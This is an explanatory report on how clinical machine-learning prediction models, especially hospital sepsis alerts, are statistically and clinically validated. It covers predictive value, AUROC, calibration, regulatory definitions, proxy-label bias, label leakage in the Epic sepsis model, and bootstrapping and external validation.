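# Statistical and Clinical Validation of Machine-Learning Prediction Models in Medicine

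## The two kinds of validation and the measures they use

A clinical prediction model is a rule learned from past patients' records that turns a patient's data into a risk or score for a present or future condition. Hospitals use such models to watch for sepsis (a reaction to infection so severe that organs start to fail), sudden deterioration and death. Some models are point scores that a clinician can add up on paper. Others are machine-learning models that run inside the hospital's record system and update the score as new results come in. Validation tests whether a model is good enough to use on patients, and it has a statistical part and a clinical part.

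Statistical validation means comparing a model's predictions with recorded outcomes in patients whose records the developers did not use to build it. Clinical validation is the check that a model predicts something staff can act on, fits the way they work, and improves their decisions or their patients' outcomes when they use it. For example, when a sepsis alert appears beside the name of a surgical patient, the nurse has to decide whether to call a doctor. That decision depends partly on how many of the patients who set off the alert really have sepsis, which is a matter for statistical validation. It also depends on whether calling would do any good, since the doctor may have started antibiotics an hour ago or may have no time to come.

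### Building a model and holding data back

Developers begin with a table of past admissions. Each row holds what staff knew about one patient at one moment (age, heart rate, white cell count and so on) together with a label, the recorded outcome that the developers want to predict. Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023), in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*, write the model as a function f(X) that takes the inputs X and predicts the outcome Y. All three are statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. In logistic regression, a classic form, the function is a weighted sum of the inputs squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

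risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Training is a search for the weights b that bring the predicted risks closest to the labels. Random forests and neural networks use a far more flexible function than the weighted sum, but their training has the same aim.

A flexible enough model will fit chance patterns in its data as well as real patterns of disease, which statisticians call overfitting. Its score on the data used to fit it is therefore too high, so developers hold some records back. They fit the model on training data, choose among candidate versions with tuning data, and score the finished model on test data that played no part in either step. A developer who looks at the test score, adjusts the model and tests again is using the test data as tuning data. Chen and colleagues advise locking the algorithm while developers are still blind to the test data, before anyone unmasks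 them.

Machine-learning engineers often use "validation" for the tuning step, so their "validation accuracy" may be a score on the same data they used to choose the final version of a model. FDA asks manufacturers to avoid that usage in their submissions in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The agency reserves "validation" for objective evidence that a device can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use.

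### The stages of evidence

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same source as the development data. Developers may set aside a random share of the records, or they may use cross-validation, in which they split the records into, say, ten parts, fit the model on nine, score it on the tenth, and rotate until every part has served as the test. Internal validation is mainly a check for overfitting, and Chen and colleagues treat it as no more than a starting point. In their imaging example, if every diseased patient went through the same scanner and a label on the image identifies that scanner, a model can score well by detecting the label. A random split would not expose this, because the held-back images have the label too.

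External validation tests the model on patients from another place or time, where the scanner label would no longer help prediction. Chen and colleagues want test data from several sites with different clinical practices, overlapping as little as possible with the training data. Researchers do not always distinguish internal from external validation. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Botoncea, Cosma and colleagues, 2026), a review of surgical prediction tools, classified each study by how its test data related to its development data, regardless of the term used in the study. It counted a random split of one hospital's patients as internal validation.

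Internal and external validation can both use only old records. In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on live patients but hides the output from the people treating them. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), lists silent testing as one way to check how well a device fits a real workflow without disturbing it. A silent trial can check only part of that fit. It can show that blood results reach the model too late, or that the score appears only after the patient has moved to intensive care. It can't show whether a nurse understands the alert, because nurses don't receive alerts during the trial.

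How staff respond to the alerts can't be studied until first live use, when a few wards switch them on and someone watches closely what staff do. IMDRF lists problems that can arise at this stage, including over-reliance on the device, dismissal of its output, and alert fatigue. It adds that some of these problems develop slowly and may not show up in testing or early use, so a first month without problems is only weak evidence that none will appear later.

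An impact study compares care or patient outcomes with and without the model. It is the only stage that directly measures whether patients are better off, and very few models reach it. Botoncea and colleagues reviewed 59 publications on tools that predict, before surgery, whether a keyhole gallbladder removal will be difficult. Four of the publications that developed a model also tested it at another site, and two evaluated a score in clinical use. The reviewers found no controlled impact study. These counts concern one operation, and 45 of the 59 tools were simple point scores, so the figures should not be applied to other kinds of tools, such as sepsis alerts. The pattern probably extends beyond this operation, though. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) reports that, across medicine, most published studies explore whether a model is feasible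 or develop one, and many promising models never move on to external validation.

### The basic measures, on 10,000 admissions

As an illustration, suppose a hospital admits 10,000 adults and 410 of them develop sepsis. Its model triggers an alert when a patient's score is at or above a set value, called the alert threshold.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 246 | 1,630 | 1,876 |
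| No alert | 164 | 7,960 | 8,124 |
| Total | 410 | 9,590 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome who get an alert: 246 of 410, or 60%. The model misses the other 164. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome who get no alert: 7,960 of 9,590, or 83%. The other 17%, or 1,630 patients, get false alerts.

A nurse who sees an alert wants to know whether the patient has sepsis, which neither percentage answers. The more useful measure is positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have or develop the outcome. From the top row, PPV is 246 of 1,876, or 13%, so there are between six and seven false alerts for each correct one. The alert is still informative, because a flagged patient's risk of sepsis is roughly three times the hospital average of 4.1%, while a patient with no alert has a risk of about 2%.

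Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is a poor measure of a model's usefulness when the outcome is rare. Here it is 82%, lower than the 96% that a model would reach by never raising an alert.

PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. With p for the share of patients who have it:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

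The next table applies the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, to 10,000 patients in three settings.

| Patients with sepsis | Caught | Missed | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 800 | 1,360 | 47% |
| 4.1% | 246 | 164 | 1,630 | 13% |
| 1% | 60 | 40 | 1,683 | 3% |

As sepsis gets rarer there are fewer true cases to catch and slightly more healthy patients to flag by mistake. An alert that is right about half the time in a very sick population is almost always wrong in a mostly well one, with no change to the software. A hospital should therefore be wary of a PPV that a vendor measured in intensive care and quotes for a general ward. (Real wards are messier than the table. Sensitivity and specificity often move as well, because a ward with more sepsis may also have more advanced sepsis, which is easier to detect.)

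All these figures have sampling error, which researchers usually express as a 95% confidence interval. With 410 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 60% has an interval of roughly 55% to 65%. With 41 cases, the interval would be about 45% to 75%, no matter how many patients without sepsis were in the study.

The figures can also exclude some patients. Chen and colleagues point out that software often discards low-quality cases before the model runs, and that these may be the hard ones. If 50 of the 410 patients with sepsis had too few readings for a score, and the model flagged 216 of the other 360, a developer could report a sensitivity of 60%. Counting the 50 as missed, as in the worst-case analysis that Chen and colleagues recommend, would lower it to 53%.

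Sensitivity, specificity and PPV are each calculated at a single threshold. If the hospital lowers the threshold, it detects more sepsis but also gets more false alerts. Discrimination is how well the score itself, across all thresholds, separates patients who have the outcome from patients who do not. Researchers usually report it as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which plots sensitivity against the false-alert rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The AUROC is the chance that, in a randomly chosen pair of patients, one with sepsis and one without, the patient with sepsis has the higher score, with ties counting as half. This hospital has 410 × 9,590, or about 3.9 million, such pairs. An AUROC of 0.5 means the score ranks patients no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means every patient with sepsis has a higher score than every patient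 without it.

Because the AUROC depends only on ranking, it is blind to whether the risks themselves are right. Halve every predicted risk and the AUROC stays exactly where it was, although a patient with a true risk of 10% now shows up as 5%. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should have the outcome. Researchers check this in a few ways:

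- They compare the average predicted risk with the overall rate of the outcome, which is 4.1% here. The name for this is calibration-in-the-large.
- They estimate a calibration slope, which is 1 in a well-calibrated model. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.
- They draw a calibration plot of predicted against observed risk across the whole range.

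Developers often train machine-learning models on a balanced sample, half with the disease and half without, because true cases are scarce. A sepsis model trained this way gives risks suited to a hospital where half the patients have sepsis. Chen and colleagues recommend correcting these risks with Bayes' theorem. For example, a predicted risk of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying this by the real odds of sepsis in the hospital, 410 to 9,590, gives odds of about 0.17, or a risk of 15%. The correction does not change the ranking of patients, so the AUROC would not have revealed the problem.

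Discrimination gets most of the attention all the same. Only nine of the 59 publications in the review by Botoncea and colleagues reported calibration.

### What regulators mean by "clinical validation"

So far "clinical validation" has meant a check that includes workflow and patient benefit, but device regulators often use the term more narrowly. The standard definitions come from IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), which divides the "clinical evaluation" of medical software into three parts.

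- Valid clinical association is the extent to which the software's output is clinically accepted or well-founded and corresponds to the real condition. For a sepsis score, this is the evidence that what it measures has something to do with sepsis.
- Analytical validation concerns whether the software correctly and reliably turns input data into output data. The same vital signs should give the same, correctly computed score.
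- Clinical validation measures the software's ability "to yield a clinically meaningful output" for its target use, in the target situation or condition.

IMDRF defines "clinically meaningful" as a positive impact on the health of an individual or population, but it accepts outcomes related to the software's function, such as "prediction of risk". Its sample measures for clinical validation are mostly sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and likelihood ratios, though they also include number needed to treat and number needed to harm, which concern what happens to patients. A manufacturer could still reasonably read the definition as satisfied by something like the 10,000-admission table, without proof that patients benefit.

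American sources also tend to use "clinical validation" this way. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, defines it as establishing that a test "acceptably identifies, measures, or predicts the concept of interest". It covers whether anyone benefits separately, under "clinical utility". Chen and colleagues begin from IMDRF's wording about clinically meaningful outcomes, but the typical study they describe has a single arm, with no randomisation, and compares the device's output with a reference standard (the best available way of establishing who has the condition) or with another device. For software that assists a clinician, they describe a study in which readers do the task with and without it, which is closer to real use but still measures accuracy. In its 2025 draft, FDA equates clinical validation with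 "performance validation" and treats "human factors validation", which tests whether people can use the device safely, as a separate exercise.

FDA adopted the 2017 definitions that December in *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017), with a preface stating that the document did not change what the agency expected in submissions. It withdrew the guidance on January 7, 2026, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). IMDRF's draft of April 2026 repeats the definitions and distinguishes external validation of the model from clinical evaluation of the whole device, including its users and their workflow. The draft also lets the evidence vary with the product. Accuracy may be the focus for a diagnostic device, while an automated insulin pump needs evidence about the therapy's effect. The European Commission's guidance on medical device software uses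 "clinical performance" instead of "clinical validation" in its heading for the third component.

In the rest of this report, "statistical validation" means testing a model's accuracy on patients outside the development data, even if a regulator calls it something else. "Clinical validation" keeps its wide sense, which includes the effect of using the model. A company that describes its sepsis model as "clinically validated" may have done only statistical validation. Readers can tell by checking whether the study compared patients treated with and without the alert.

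### Estimated utility and observed impact

The term "clinical utility" is ambiguous. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group defines it as the conclusion that using a product will lead to a net improvement in health "or provide useful information" about diagnosis, treatment, management or prevention. Providing useful information is a much easier standard to meet than improving health.

Estimated utility is different from observed impact. Estimating utility requires only recorded predictions, recorded outcomes and assumptions about the value of each correct and each false alert. A common measure is net benefit, which sets true positives against false positives weighted by the harm of acting needlessly. These estimates take little effort and can rule out a model that would be useless even if clinicians acted on every alert. But they depend on an assumption about how clinicians will respond. If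 each of the 1,876 alerts leads to a fifteen-minute visit from a doctor, the hospital spends 469 hours to reach 246 patients with sepsis. The table doesn't show how many nurses would call a doctor, or how many of the 246 were already on antibiotics. Clinical impact is how care and patient outcomes change once the alerts are on, and measuring it requires a comparison with patients whose clinicians did not have them.

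A model can reach routine use without anyone having made that comparison. Mansmann and Ön describe PHREND, software developed from a German registry that predicts which therapy a patient with multiple sclerosis should switch to. It is a certified medical device that clinicians can already use. Mansmann, Ön and two co-authors built a model by the same method on a large French dataset and got similar prognostic results, which supports the method more than PHREND itself. It is still unclear whether patients do better on the treatments PHREND proposes. Mansmann and Ön outline a trial that could answer this by randomising groups of patients. They calculate that it would need 1,380 patients in each arm and about four years to detect a rise in treatment success from 65% to 70% over two years. That sample size matches the usual formula for randomising patients individually. Randomising whole practices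 would normally require more patients, because those in the same practice tend to resemble each other.

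## Defining the outcome and the moment of prediction

The illustrative hospital example assumed that staff knew which 410 of the 10,000 admitted patients had sepsis. In practice, someone must make clinical judgements before any statistical analysis about what counts as sepsis, when it starts, which patients to include and what staff should do about a warning. A mistake in these judgements is hard to catch later because the test data normally carry the same kind of label as the training data, so a model can predict the wrong outcome very accurately at many hospitals.

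### A specification for a sepsis alert

It helps to begin with the action, since the other choices follow from it. Suppose a hospital wants a nurse to go and look at patients who may be developing sepsis that nobody has noticed yet. A specification for that alert could be as short as this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who? | Adults in the emergency department or on a general ward who have had a first set of vital signs. Not patients in intensive care or on comfort care only, and not patients whose clinicians have already ordered blood cultures, a lactate test or intravenous antibiotics for a suspected infection. |
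| What? | Sepsis, by a named definition, within the next 12 hours. Two clinicians check the label against the full notes in a random sample of patients. |
| When? | Every 15 minutes until the first of those orders, using only values that the record already holds at that minute. |
| For which action? | A nurse examines the patient within 15 minutes and calls a doctor if worried. The doctor decides about tests and antibiotics. |

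(Blood cultures look for bacteria in the blood, and a high lactate can mean that tissues are short of oxygen. Doctors often order both when they suspect sepsis.)

The alert prompts an examination rather than antibiotics because the evidence for rapid treatment is stronger for some patients than for others. *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis* (2026) links timely antibiotics to lower 30-day mortality in 29,647 adults with presumed bacterial sepsis. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025) covers a broader group of 34,087 patients, about 40% of whom had only possible sepsis. Very few of those with possible sepsis went on to develop it, and the timing of antibiotics made little difference to their outcomes. Both studies are observational, so neither can fully separate the effect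 of early treatment from the reasons doctors had for giving it. But a patient flagged by an alert with a PPV of 13% probably has more in common with the patients with possible sepsis than with those with presumed sepsis.

A different action would change every row. A manager forecasting tomorrow's demand for intensive care beds should include patients already on antibiotics, since they need beds too, and would need only one prediction each evening.

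### One model, three definitions of sepsis

No single test determines whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers identify it by applying a rule to the patient's record. The usual rule in research is Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of 2016. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance of deep-learning-based sepsis risk assessment* (2025) gives one way to compute it, which requires both suspected infection and organ failure. Suspected infection is a blood culture order that comes within 24 hours of antibiotics or is followed by antibiotics within 72 hours. Organ failure is a change of at least two points on a standard organ-failure score within 72 hours of the suspected infection.

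Half of that rule describes what doctors did. If nobody suspects an infection, nobody orders cultures, and the patient cannot count as a sepsis case however ill they become. If a model flags such a patient, the flag counts as a false positive.

Other definitions of sepsis give different results. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one model against three definitions. The model came from Epic Systems, which sells a widely used US hospital record system. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model applies the same fixed weights everywhere. Version 2, released in November 2022, is a set of decision trees that each health system trains on its own records. Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on about 250,000 encounters (visits or stays) at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US,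 with Sepsis-3 as the label. They then ran it silently on 198,494 later encounters between March and August 2024.

| | SEP-1 | Sepsis-3 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | US hospital quality reporting | Research and model building | Public health surveillance |
| What starts the clock | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | Culture or antibiotics | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction |
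| Encounters with sepsis | 1.2% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 6.8% | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Median warning time | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours |

The AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises PPV (also called precision) across all levels of sensitivity.

The model had its highest AUROC on SEP-1 but its highest precision on Sepsis-3, because precision, unlike the AUROC, falls as the condition gets rarer. Among the same 198,494 encounters, there are fewer than half as many cases under SEP-1 as under Sepsis-3, so a larger share of the alerts is false.

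The PPV formula shows how large the effect is. At the balanced threshold for Sepsis-3, the model had a sensitivity of 82.4% and a false-alert rate of 19.3%. With those figures and an incidence of 1.2%, PPV would be about 5%. The actual PPV for SEP-1 was 6.8%, so the model's better separation helped, but not enough to make up for the rarer outcome. The Adult Sepsis Event is more common than SEP-1 but has the lowest PPV, because the model separates those patients less well.

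A score that ranked patients at random would have an AUPRC equal to the incidence. The model's AUPRC is about 13 times that baseline for SEP-1, 8 times for Sepsis-3 and between 5 and 6 times for the Adult Sepsis Event. Ranking the three definitions by AUROC gives the same order.

None of the three sepsis definitions is the single correct one. Dutta and colleagues describe the infection criteria in Sepsis-3 as more sensitive and less specific than those of the Adult Sepsis Event, which requires sustained antibiotic treatment. The comparison shows that two vendors using different definitions could report AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.85 for the same software on the same patients.

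The choice of patients can matter even more than the definition. About 68% of these encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those visits met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Including them raises the AUROC because patients with minor problems, such as sprained ankles, are easy to rank below patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 rather than 0.89. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that plans to use the alert mainly on admitted patients.

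An early dispute about version 1 also arose from differences in how sepsis was defined and timed. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan reported much worse accuracy than Epic had. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said in Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had relied on billing codes, which Singh considered imprecise and not what matters to a health system or its patients.

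### When the label stands in for something else

Billing codes are one example of a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome developers care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case of a proxy going wrong. It studied a commercial algorithm that helped to select US patients for a programme of extra support with complex health needs. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. It automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for the programme, and prompted doctors to consider the programme for patients from the 55th percentile up.

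The algorithm was sound as a predictor of cost, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But at the same score, Black patients were in worse health, with more chronic illnesses, higher blood pressure and worse diabetes. They received less care for the same level of need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year, so an accurate forecast of cost understated their need.

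To estimate the consequences, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They measured need by the number of chronic conditions, which is also a choice of label.

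In a second experiment, the researchers isolated the effect of the label more directly by training three new models that differed only in the outcome they were trained to predict. They used two-thirds of their data for training and the remaining third for testing.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% by risk | Share of all costs in that group | Share of active chronic conditions in that group |
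|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model was best at predicting its own label, but all three predicted the other labels reasonably well. The racial make-up of the top group varied far more between models than accuracy did. Someone who compared the models only on accuracy could have picked any of them without noticing this difference.

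The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. This example concerns one product, and the manufacturer was already working on a fix when the paper came out. Testing the original algorithm at more hospitals would not have exposed the problem if every hospital had used cost as the outcome.

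### When clinicians would have acted

A label also needs a time, and a warning may not be useful at the time a patient meets the definition. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written case histories from eight real sepsis patients and asked them to choose when to start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

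*Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (2026) uses a public dataset from a 2019 competition, in which the label switches from negative to positive six hours before the estimated onset of sepsis. This is a common way to set up the prediction task. However, a model that reproduced this label perfectly would give its first warning about an hour after the average clinician in the survey wanted antibiotics running. The specification above therefore uses a 12-hour prediction horizon.

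All eight patients in the survey had sepsis, so it can't show how often the same clinicians would have treated someone who turned out not to have it. Reading a case history is also easier than noticing one patient among thirty on a night shift. The seven hours suggest that the standard onset time is late for treatment decisions, but these limits make them a poor correction to apply to every model.

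### Label leakage

If clinicians act before the patient meets the definition, their actions enter the record before the "onset" that the model is supposed to predict. The model can then use those actions as evidence. This is label leakage, and on an ordinary ward it could go like this:

1. At 14:00 a doctor thinks a feverish patient may have sepsis and orders a lactate test, blood cultures and antibiotics.
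2. At 14:20 the model updates. Antibiotics are among its inputs, so the score jumps above the alert threshold.
3. At 14:55 new results complete the criteria for sepsis.
4. Months later, a researcher takes the patient's highest score before 14:55 and records a correct prediction, 35 minutes ahead of onset.

Nothing in the fourth step is false. But the alert reached a doctor who had already acted on the same suspicion 20 minutes earlier.

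Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the moment of prediction matters for version 1 of the Epic model. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. Their definition of sepsis combined the Adult Sepsis Event and SEP-1. The hospital had already stored a score for each patient every 20 minutes, and a score of 6 or more triggered an alert. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a lactate test, blood cultures, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

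The researchers took each patient's highest score within a window, then shortened the window twice.

| Predictions included | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The top row includes scores recorded after the patient already had sepsis, so it does not measure prediction. The middle row is the conventional test. The bottom row comes closest to the situation in which an alert could give a doctor new information. Its PPV of 5% is about what the hospital would get by flagging patients at random.

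In Kamran and colleagues' separate analysis of each type of order, the AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, when they counted only predictions made before the blood culture order. It was 0.61 when they used the order for fluids as the cutoff. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect infection, so this pattern fits the explanation that the model's predictions reflected their suspicion. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said that some of the model's data probably encode clinical suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally".

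Earlier predictions also have less data to draw on, so leakage does not explain the whole fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. At the first sign of treatment, the median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record, compared with 79 by the time they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.06 more.

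The method of scoring may also help to explain an AUROC slightly below 0.5. For patients with neither sepsis nor any of the listed orders, the analysis included all scores up to discharge, typically over several days, while half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission. The longer period gave the first group more chances to receive one high score.

Treatment orders are only a proxy for clinical recognition. A surgeon may prescribe antibiotics as a routine precaution, and a doctor may order a lactate test for a patient with a bleed, so some of the predictions that the researchers excluded could still have been new information to the clinical team. Recognition can also come before the order, since a nurse may have been worried for an hour before anyone entered one.

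These results come from one medical centre and the older version of the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports a similar check of version 2 at four health systems, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis.

In response to the Michigan study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows. The spokesperson said they had found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, and that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner without greater use of them overall. If those effects are real, they matter more than any AUROC. An alert could help by prompting a slow team to finish what it had started, even if it never detected a case before the team did. The mortality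 figure is weak evidence, though. It matches a before-and-after study that, as Dutta and colleagues note, identified sepsis patients from billing codes and may have counted more mild cases once staff were looking harder for sepsis, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

Version 1's inputs at least existed when the model used them. Studies of old records can have a cruder form of leakage, in which the model uses facts that nobody had at the time. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage of Same-Admission Clinical Outcomes* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital. Its three models predicted death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, which hospitals finalise after discharge, and got AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98. The strongest predictors included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative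 care.

Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 prediction studies that used the same public database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within a single admission, 37 (40.2%) used that admission's codes as inputs, despite a warning against this in the database's documentation. It is unknown whether the error is as common in studies of private hospital data.

### Checks on an outcome and a time point

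A reviewer can test most of this without rebuilding the model. The checks below apply to any medical condition, and several require only the study's methods section.

- Read the rule for the label and mark every element that depends on a clinician's decision to order, treat or bill. Then ask which ill patients the rule would leave out. A chart review helps, but its size matters. Dutta and colleagues checked 35 random records, enough to expose a gross programming error but too few to estimate how often the label is wrong.
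- Ask for the results under a second reasonable definition, and separately for the patients who would actually get the alerts.
- If the label is a proxy, compare who ends up in the high-risk group under a more direct measure. In the 2019 cost study this comparison revealed what the accuracy figures did not.
- Look for inputs that form part of the outcome. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026), a systematic review, found many models that identified kidney disease from the same laboratory values that doctors use to define it. Such a model may be handy for sorting records, but its high AUROC is no evidence of early warning.
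- Fix the moment of prediction first, then find out when each input reached the record. Ramadan and colleagues recommend going by the time at which the system stored the value. A blood sample from 10:00 may have no result until 11:30. Even a flag that reads "present on admission" can mislead, because coders add it after they have assigned the diagnosis codes. The same authors want every paper to include a short statement of when each class of variable becomes available.
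- Show clinicians a sample of cases, including some without the condition, and ask when they would have acted. If most would act before the model's label turns positive, the developers need an earlier outcome or a longer horizon.
- Score the model again using only predictions from before the first relevant order, next to a simple model that cannot use orders. The fall may be small. For models of deterioration on the wards, *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (2026) reports that the AUROC typically dropped by less than 0.05 among patients who had not yet received the treatment in question. The reviewer should also ask how many patients with the outcome remain in the restricted test. If clinicians had already acted on nearly all of them before the first score appeared, there may be little for an early alert to do.

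## Checking predictions on patients the model has not seen

Once developers have decided which outcome to predict and when to make the prediction, they can measure how well the model works on patients it has not seen. They usually start by reusing their own records in a way that corrects for overfitting. Then they, or preferably someone else, test the finished model on patients from other hospitals and later years.

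### Reusing one dataset

A model's apparent performance is its score on the data developers used to build it. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, use records from 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days, to show how misleading this score can be. They fitted models to samples of various sizes, using four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten columns of random noise. A model built on all the patients had an AUROC of 0.815. In small samples, the apparent AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

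Many developers set aside a random 30% of the records as a test set. Collins and colleagues advise against this for most medical datasets. With 200 of these patients, a 70:30 split leaves 140 for building the model and 60 for testing it, and only about nine of those 60 would have died. The model is worse than one built on all 200 patients, and the test set is too small to measure how good it is. A researcher who dislikes the result can also split the data again until the result improves. In a very large dataset, splitting does less harm but adds little, because overfitting is slight. Collins and colleagues accept splitting for models that take too long to train hundreds of times, provided both parts are very large.

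Their usual recommendation is bootstrapping, which uses every patient for both purposes:

1. Build the model on all the data and record its apparent AUROC.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size by picking patients at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Build a new model on that sample, repeating every step of the original work. Score it on the sample and then on the original data.
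4. Take the difference between the two scores, which estimates the optimism due to overfitting.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 500 times, and subtract the average optimism from the apparent AUROC.

If the apparent AUROC is 0.85 and the average optimism is 0.04, the corrected AUROC is 0.81. "Every step" in the third line includes choosing the predictors. Developers who pick the best 20 of 900 variables beforehand and bootstrap only the final fit will underestimate the optimism. Cross-validation, described in the first section, often gives similar results if it also repeats every step.

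Bootstrapping measures how well a model-building procedure works with a given amount of data. A regulator has to judge one locked product, which bootstrapping doesn't test. The FDA statisticians' advice to keep test data sealed is therefore compatible with bootstrapping, especially since they want those data to come from other sites.

With records from several hospitals or regions, developers can use internal-external cross-validation. They leave out one hospital, build the model on the rest, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for every hospital. The final model still uses all the data, and the spread of results gives an early idea of how much performance varies between places. Collins and colleagues give the example of ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts deterioration in adults admitted with covid-19. When its developers left out each region of Britain in turn, the AUROC stayed between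 0.75 and 0.77.

### Other hospitals and later years

In external validation, researchers apply a finished model to new data exactly as its developers specified, without refitting it, as Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*. The new patients should resemble those for whom a hospital would use the model, but patients in convenient datasets often don't. UK Biobank, for instance, enrolled only people aged 40 to 69, so researchers can't use it to learn how a model works in 80-year-olds.

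Developers sometimes attempt external validation with the original data by training the model on earlier years and testing it on later ones. The resulting model reflects outdated care. If they instead train on recent years and test on earlier ones, they learn only how well the model would have worked in the past. Collins and colleagues prefer using all the data to build the model and testing it later on new patients. They also criticise journals that refuse to publish a new model without external validation, because this rule encourages authors to use any second dataset they can find, however small or unsuitable.

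Independent researchers are better placed to run the test, but they have little incentive to. Collins and colleagues suspect that journals prefer papers on new models, and that developers are less likely to publish a poor result about their own. If a company keeps its model secret, outsiders may be unable to test it. Published external validations are therefore probably too favourable overall.

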